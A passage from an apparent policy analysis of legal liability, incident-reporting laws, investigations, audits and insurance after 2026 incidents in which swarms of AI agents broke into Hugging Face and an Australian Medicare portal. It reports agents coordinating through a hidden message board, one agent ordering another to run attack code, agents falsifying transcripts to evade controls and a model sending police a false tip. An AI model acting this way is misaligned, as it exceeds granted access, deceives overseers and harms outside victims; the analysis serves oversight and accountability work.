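| Developer | 50% | $5 million | $7.14 million |
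| Start-up | 30% | $0 | $0 |
| Hosting company | 20% | $2 million | $2.86 million |
| Victim receives | | $7 million | $10 million |

Under joint liability, the victim can collect the full $10 million from either solvent company. The last column shows the result if the two then divide the missing $3 million in proportion to their shares (5 to 2). The developer takes on 5/7 of it, or about $2.14 million, and the hosting company about $0.86 million.

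The rules vary by state. California generally makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses like these. In Texas, a defendant is normally jointly liable only if its share of the responsibility exceeds 50%, so in this example nobody would have to cover the start-up's part and the victim would receive $7 million.

Operators in cybercrime often cannot be found, which leaves the same gap in the victim's compensation as an insolvent company would. Joint liability protects the victim and gives developers a reason to check who runs their models. But it can be harsh, because if the developer also became insolvent, the hosting company would owe $10 million for an accident in which its own share was $2 million. For swarms, joint liability still seems the better default, because the companies that build and run agents can choose their partners, demand insurance and keep records, and the victim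 usually cannot.

### Claims and inquiries after the 2026 incidents

Hugging Face, the most obvious claimant, has not gone to court. Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, drawing on Politico, reports that the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said it lacked the time and resources for a legal fight. He asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources as compensation. Hugging Face may also face claims itself, since The Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) warns that a company can be liable for the data breach that results when agents break into its systems.

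LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's systems without authorisation, including through agents, and does not ask for damages. The suit appears to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems, according to CNBC, cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". On November 12, non-profit organisations brought a much broader case in California against five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The organisations want to freeze the development of advanced AI that can escape human control, as Atkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*.

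The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating AI companies. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. The subpoenas cover the security incidents and the companies' marketing and privacy policies. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it could compare what the companies told customers about safety with what their staff knew. Consumer law applies less clearly to the harm a company suffers from an intrusion. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in mid-October over alleged breaches of consumer protection law.

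The Australian inquiries concern a single agent, but they have produced the most detailed public account of how a company dealt with a victim. The agent was researching medical spending when it entered the Medicare statistics portal on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by August 12 but waited until September 10 to email a public address for security tips, according to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

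OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee on October 6. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. A victim that does not know about an intrusion cannot sue, so legal liability may depend on whether the company responsible chooses to disclose it.

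It remains unclear whether the Medicare breach was a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a compilation of other outlets' reports, states that the agent broke no current law, but the government has not published the review's findings. When a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because no law had been broken, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

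## Rules for deploying, reporting and investigating groups of agents

The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach because OpenAI chose to send an email. Reporting laws require companies to disclose at least some incidents. In July 2025, only China and the European Union required reports about general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect at the start of 2027. How much each law helps with a swarm depends on who must report, which events trigger a report, how soon the report is due, and whether the law covers agents acting together or only a single model.

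### What counts as an incident

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds fixed reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

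California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and both require them to report a "critical safety incident". Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) gives New York's narrow definition. The main category is a disaster in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

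| Law | Whom it binds | Trigger | Deadline | Wording on groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | Without undue delay | Refers to an AI system, but includes indirect harm |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Refers to a frontier model |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Refers to a frontier model |

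Illinois's SB 315 contains similar requirements and adds independent audits, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* explains.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider the Hugging Face intrusion serious enough to require a report. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July agents falsified parts of their transcripts, so an official could have argued that this provision covered them. New York would probably reach the same result, because its thresholds are much the same.

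The thresholds are also awkward for swarms because the $1 billion has to come from a single incident. If 700 agents each destroyed $2 million worth of property at a different company, the total would be $1.4 billion, but the developer could argue that these were 700 incidents. Lawmakers could prevent this argument by treating the acts of agents that share work or results as one incident.

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the intrusion. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider that the Act required it to do so but warn that it may not cover future incidents. One weak point is that the Act exempts most research and testing before a model goes on the market. A small share of the July attackers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. If all had been copies of the internal model, the duty to report would have been much less certain.

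### When the clock starts

New York's 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one has, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents.

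A short reporting deadline does little if a company takes months to notice what its agents have done. If the July intrusion had met New York's threshold, OpenAI's report would have been due by July 23, three days after it matched its records with Hugging Face's. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21, so it would have met the deadline even though one of its teams had seen the message board in May. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to police in Philadelphia on July 18, and Anthropic took 72 days to detect it.

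A duty to monitor would help more with early detection than an even shorter reporting deadline. OpenAI asked California for something similar on August 22. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* reports that OpenAI wants developers to watch models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass other companies' security. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Diario TI is more cautious about this, because OpenAI complained about fragmented state rules in its 2025 letter to the governor but didn't name the bill. Even with the proposed monitoring, a company that detected another intrusion like July's wouldn't have to report it unless California also lowered the reporting threshold.

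California may go further. On November 18 the state published recommendations for new legislation, including safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). The recommendations are not yet binding.

### Guidance that covers groups

US federal guidance covers groups of agents more fully than the state laws do. On October 16, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for training and testing agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define a "control incident" as one in which "one or more" agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or human oversight their operator put in place. The guidance also has a category for near misses, which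 are events that could foreseeably have become control incidents.

An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. By May 26, OpenAI's agents were using a message board to reach the public internet, so a control incident was probably under way more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

Several of the practices would have made a difference that summer. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists single-use infrastructure, network access through a monitored gateway, and decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. A separate package store for each run would have removed the place where agents left notes for one another. The agencies also want operators to check that their monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents, and to restart only if senior leaders accept the risk. On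 July 7, OpenAI's leaders let testing resume without understanding the board's significance, so requiring their approval would have helped little unless someone had first explained it to them.

The word "uninstructed" is hard to apply when agents give each other orders. The guidance excludes actions that an "adversarial source" directed, for example by planting hidden text that gives an agent orders. In July, one agent ran code on Hugging Face's systems after another agent posted "GO". The group as a whole acted without instructions, but the agent that ran the code was following an order, so an investigator who considered it separately would have to decide whether the agent that posted "GO" was an adversarial source. NIST could settle this by counting an action as uninstructed when another of the operator's own agents ordered it, unless a person authorised the order.

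NIST plans to revise its main handbook on incident response and to examine how organisations should log what agents do, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. In August 2025, NIST proposed separate sets of security controls for single agents and for multi-agent systems. Controls for multi-agent systems seem necessary, because when Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to such systems, no framework covered a majority of the threats in any of the nine categories. They used generative AI to help draw up the list of threats, and one certified professional did the initial review, so the general gap is more believable than the exact scores.

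Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, also discusses systems with several agents. It recommends that organisations limit in advance what agents can access and make particular people accountable for them. It too is guidance, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

The White House accord of September 2026 is less detailed. Companies promised to work with independent auditors and to try to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The promise can cover a swarm as well as a lone agent, but it is voluntary. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force whose name uses the administration's term for AI, has since called incident reporting a duty. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*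 notes that no means of enforcement or penalty is publicly known. The task force is considering mandatory rules and has 120 days from October 4, until the beginning of February 2027, to make recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

### Who would report what

If a developer's test agents form an unplanned group and break into another company, as happened in July, but injure no one, the developer may have to tell the EU's AI Office. In the United States, it can voluntarily inform NIST and the NSA, and the task force expects a report, but the state laws don't require one. None of these state or federal AI rules gives the victim a right to hear about the break-in from the developer.

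Now suppose the accounting company builds its repair group from two providers' models, one for the coordinator and the other for the workers. The coordinator mistakes a supplier's database for test data and tells the workers to wipe it. The coordinator's provider has a record of a mistaken instruction, and the workers' provider has a record of agents obeying their coordinator. Neither provider has evidence of a critical safety incident, and the accounting company isn't a frontier developer. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that buying an ordinary AI application does not by itself bring a business under the developer rules.

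If the database held personal data about people in Europe, data protection law would generally give the supplier 72 hours to notify the authorities. The victim might therefore be the only company with a clear duty to report. Contracts could fill part of this gap. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May called for stronger terms on incident notices and vendors' duties. The accounting company could require both providers to preserve their logs after an incident and share them with the same investigator.

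A criminal who runs a group of agents on open-weight models and rented hardware won't report anything, and the developers that released the models don't receive the agents' requests. The federal definition of a control incident doesn't apply either, because the operator told the agents to attack.

| Group | Who may have to report | Who else has useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's internal test | The developer, to the EU's AI Office | The victim |
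| Customer's group on two providers' models | The victim, to a data protection authority | The customer and both providers |
| Criminal's group on open-weight models | The victim, under data breach or cybersecurity laws | The cloud company that rented out the hardware |

### Near misses, candour and victims

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents in training, testing and internal use. It also recommends that lawmakers specify which data developers must preserve and require developers to follow up on repairs. These changes would have covered the warnings of May and June.

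Requiring developers to report every serious flag would produce too many reports. At the rate of serious flags in OpenAI's test of Astra, a developer that ran 30,000 tasks a day would file nearly 7,000 reports a year, and regulators could easily miss the one about a message board. A narrower rule would suit swarms better. It could, for example, require developers to report when agents from separate runs communicate without permission, or when an agent gains administrator access to a service that other agents share.

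Companies also have a reason to write vague reports. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that a candid report records what engineers knew and which safeguards failed, which is information a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. To reassure companies, the European Commission states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. New York exempts the reports from its public records law. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours that reward early and honest reports.

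Secrecy keeps other developers from learning about a failure they could repeat, and an overly generous safe harbour leaves victims without compensation. A reasonable rule would protect a company's own analysis of its mistakes but leave its logs available to courts.

There should be a separate rule for notifying victims. The TechRadar article, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. It complains that the federal practices address only organisations that train, test or run agents. Mitiga sells security products, but the complaint is fair. A developer that finds another organisation's credentials in its agents' files should have to tell that organisation within a fixed time, whether or not the incident is catastrophic.

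### Audits before anything goes wrong

An auditor can inspect the package store before agents start using it, whereas reports arrive after the harm. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have required third-party audits, but lawmakers left them out of SB 53, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) recounts. Illinois requires such audits every year from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

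Auditors in Illinois check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. If the framework doesn't cover communication between agents, a developer whose agents share an open message board could still pass. A federal draft bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would close this gap. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that licensed auditors would also judge whether the developer's measures are adequate for catastrophic risks. In exchange, the draft would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. If Congress then failed to update the federal rules, states couldn't respond to what they had learned about swarms.

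Two California bills would set rules for auditors, which matters because a developer usually chooses and pays its auditor. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of conduct. Tam's overview of state requirements in late November covers laws from California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut but neither bill. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House task force, has suggested that auditors report to corporate boards while the government keeps the power to check their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

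### METR's proposal and OpenAI's terms

After an incident, investigators have to find out why it happened, and an audit is of limited use for that. Shortly after OpenAI disclosed its role in the July intrusion, METR, which later studied the intrusion, proposed that companies log incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, the investigation of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes questions such an investigation should answer, including whether copies of a model colluded, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR had already documented 44 incidents at four developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

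OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation, but on much narrower terms.

| What METR proposed in July | What investigators had in August |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | No access to the internal model behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, supplied by OpenAI in stages |
| Interviews with staff | Answers from OpenAI staff |
| Searching the training data for similar behaviour | Earlier incidents in training out of scope |
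| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues included over 100 excerpts from chains of thought in their private report to OpenAI. OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty word for word, and they paraphrased some of the others. They took no payment beyond the free API credits.

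An essay in War on the Rocks, a security policy magazine, objects that outside scrutiny began only after OpenAI had detected and framed the incident. OpenAI then chose the period and supplied much of the data. More broadly, the essay criticizes "performative restraint", in which companies announce voluntary safeguards but still decide what these require. Investigators also depend on the company for future invitations, which gives them a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks them to be.

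Wijk and colleagues concede much of this last point. They write that they were aware they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions and say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions. They point out that OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied broader data after they criticised the first set.

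The published report gives their defence considerable support. It contradicts OpenAI's explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and a company using its redaction rights to control the findings would have had good reason to object to that. The limits on scope did more harm because they left OpenAI itself to answer the questions that matter most for accountability, such as why it missed the warnings.

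### Compulsory investigation

Aviation has a stronger model in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can investigate a crash without an airline's invitation. It can demand records and testimony, and decides which questions to ask. Manufacturers take part because they understand their aircraft, but the board determines the probable cause. Its purpose is to prevent further accidents, and US law keeps its final reports out of damages suits, although claimants can use the underlying facts. An AI board with similar powers could have extended the July investigation back to April, when an agent first wrote an arbitrary file to the package store.

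It could also order a developer to preserve the model involved and run it again in isolation, to test whether the agents would have attacked without one another's encouragement. The investigators in August could not do this.

The comparison with the NTSB has limits. Its investigations usually take a year or more, and a developer may have replaced its models several times by then. An AI board would therefore have to publish early findings and warn other developers before completing its investigation. It would also handle valuable trade secrets and compete for staff with the companies it investigates. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim describes how readily these companies hire outside experts.

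Investigative bodies that are independent by law also need protection from political interference. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that examined major hacks, had no power to compel evidence, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. GovAI recommends compulsory independent investigations only for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which would keep the cost manageable. For swarms, assessments of seriousness should include how many agents took part and what access they gained, because a near miss may cause no damage.

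### Evaluators inside the company

Even a powerful investigation board acts only after an incident. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer over a long period, can examine models before release. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In November, the blogger Zvi, in *AI #195*, referred to OpenAI's new "somewhat embedded evaluators", which suggests that they are not fully embedded.

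An embedded evaluator could have connected the May observation of the message board with the June 27 alert, because they would not have been limited to one team's runs. But they would have needed permission to read transcripts from any run and to talk to security staff. They would also have needed a way to report to someone outside the company if OpenAI ignored them, because an evaluator who can report only to the developer is closer to a consultant.

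The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has used a similar arrangement for decades, keeping examiners permanently at the largest banks. Dozens of them were at JPMorgan when it lost about $6 billion on derivatives in 2012, but being on site did not ensure that they noticed the danger in time. Evaluators can also grow sympathetic to the people they see every day, so developers should rotate them, and someone other than the developer should appoint and pay them.

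### Limits on groups and access

Lawmakers could try to make large swarms rarer by limiting how many agents can write to the same service. This would restrict the size of an unplanned group without forbidding large numbers of isolated agents, so it makes more sense than capping the number of agents that a company may run. The July agents were officially working alone, so a limit of 100 agents per team would not have affected them. A limit on the total number of agents a company runs would have stopped them, but it would also have stopped OpenAI's mathematics project, which had 10,000 agents. A limit per service would still slow down legitimate teams that share a code repository, so companies would need a way to get exceptions.

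Governments can also restrict who may use a model. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer. Hashim was glad the government acted at all but criticised the lack of defined standards for a safe release. Altman told his staff that OpenAI would prefer a different arrangement to these ad hoc rules in the long term. Such limits do little to control internal use, however. Within weeks, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol helped attack Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's test environment, where no customer approval applied.

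### Shared warnings and customer checks

Providers can share information with one another without waiting for a regulator. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments from formal reports to an authority. For a swarm spread across several providers, the most useful information to share would be payment details, network addresses and lists of stolen credentials. Companies could compare scrambled versions of the credentials to find matches without revealing the rest of their lists.

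Critics of sharing customer information between providers worry mainly about privacy, since a false alarm at one provider could get an innocent security tester banned by all the others. Competitors that regularly exchange information about customers may also break competition law. A sharing scheme therefore needs a narrow list of permitted data and a way for customers to appeal. The scheme would still miss models that criminals run themselves.

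In those cases, the cloud company that rents out the hardware may be the only business able to identify the operator. In a 2023 proposal published by GovAI, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim said the US government should ensure that companies selling computing power check who their customers are, as banks do. They were responding to the risks of highly capable models. Running a dozen agents takes far less hardware than training such a model, so checks that apply only to very large purchases would miss attackers who do this.

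Checking every customer's identity would be expensive and would expose many innocent people to identity theft. It would also do little to stop criminals who break into a company's cloud account, since the company has already passed the check. A cheaper alternative is to verify customers who rent many powerful AI chips or whose machines are the subject of complaints, and to preserve the records of those machines when a victim reports an attack.

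### Insurance

Insurers could reward good practice without a new law by charging more to companies whose agents share credentials or lack group monitoring. To do this they need to know which precautions work, and Hoefer expects incident reports to help them find out. A requirement to carry insurance would also protect victims when a start-up that runs agents cannot pay.

Swarms are difficult to insure because many customers can suffer losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 million loss. It should expect ten claims a year, totaling $100 million. If the losses are independent, a reserve of $200 million covers every claim in more than 99.8% of years. But if all 1,000 companies run agents on the same model, a single flaw might cause losses at all of them. In the extreme case, the insurer pays nothing in 99% of years and owes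 $10 billion in the remaining 1%. The average annual cost is the same, but the $200 million reserve would cover only a fiftieth of the claims in a year when the flaw caused losses.

Insurers can limit their exposure to a shared failure by spreading their cover across different models or capping what they pay for it, but both leave some customers without full protection. In 2025, some American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. A government could promise to pay losses above a certain level, as the United States does for terrorism, but taxpayers would then carry the risk of the worst swarm incidents and developers would have less reason to prevent them. Lawmakers who choose this option should at least make the promise conditional on the precautions that would otherwise lower a premium, such as separate credentials and monitoring across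 runs.
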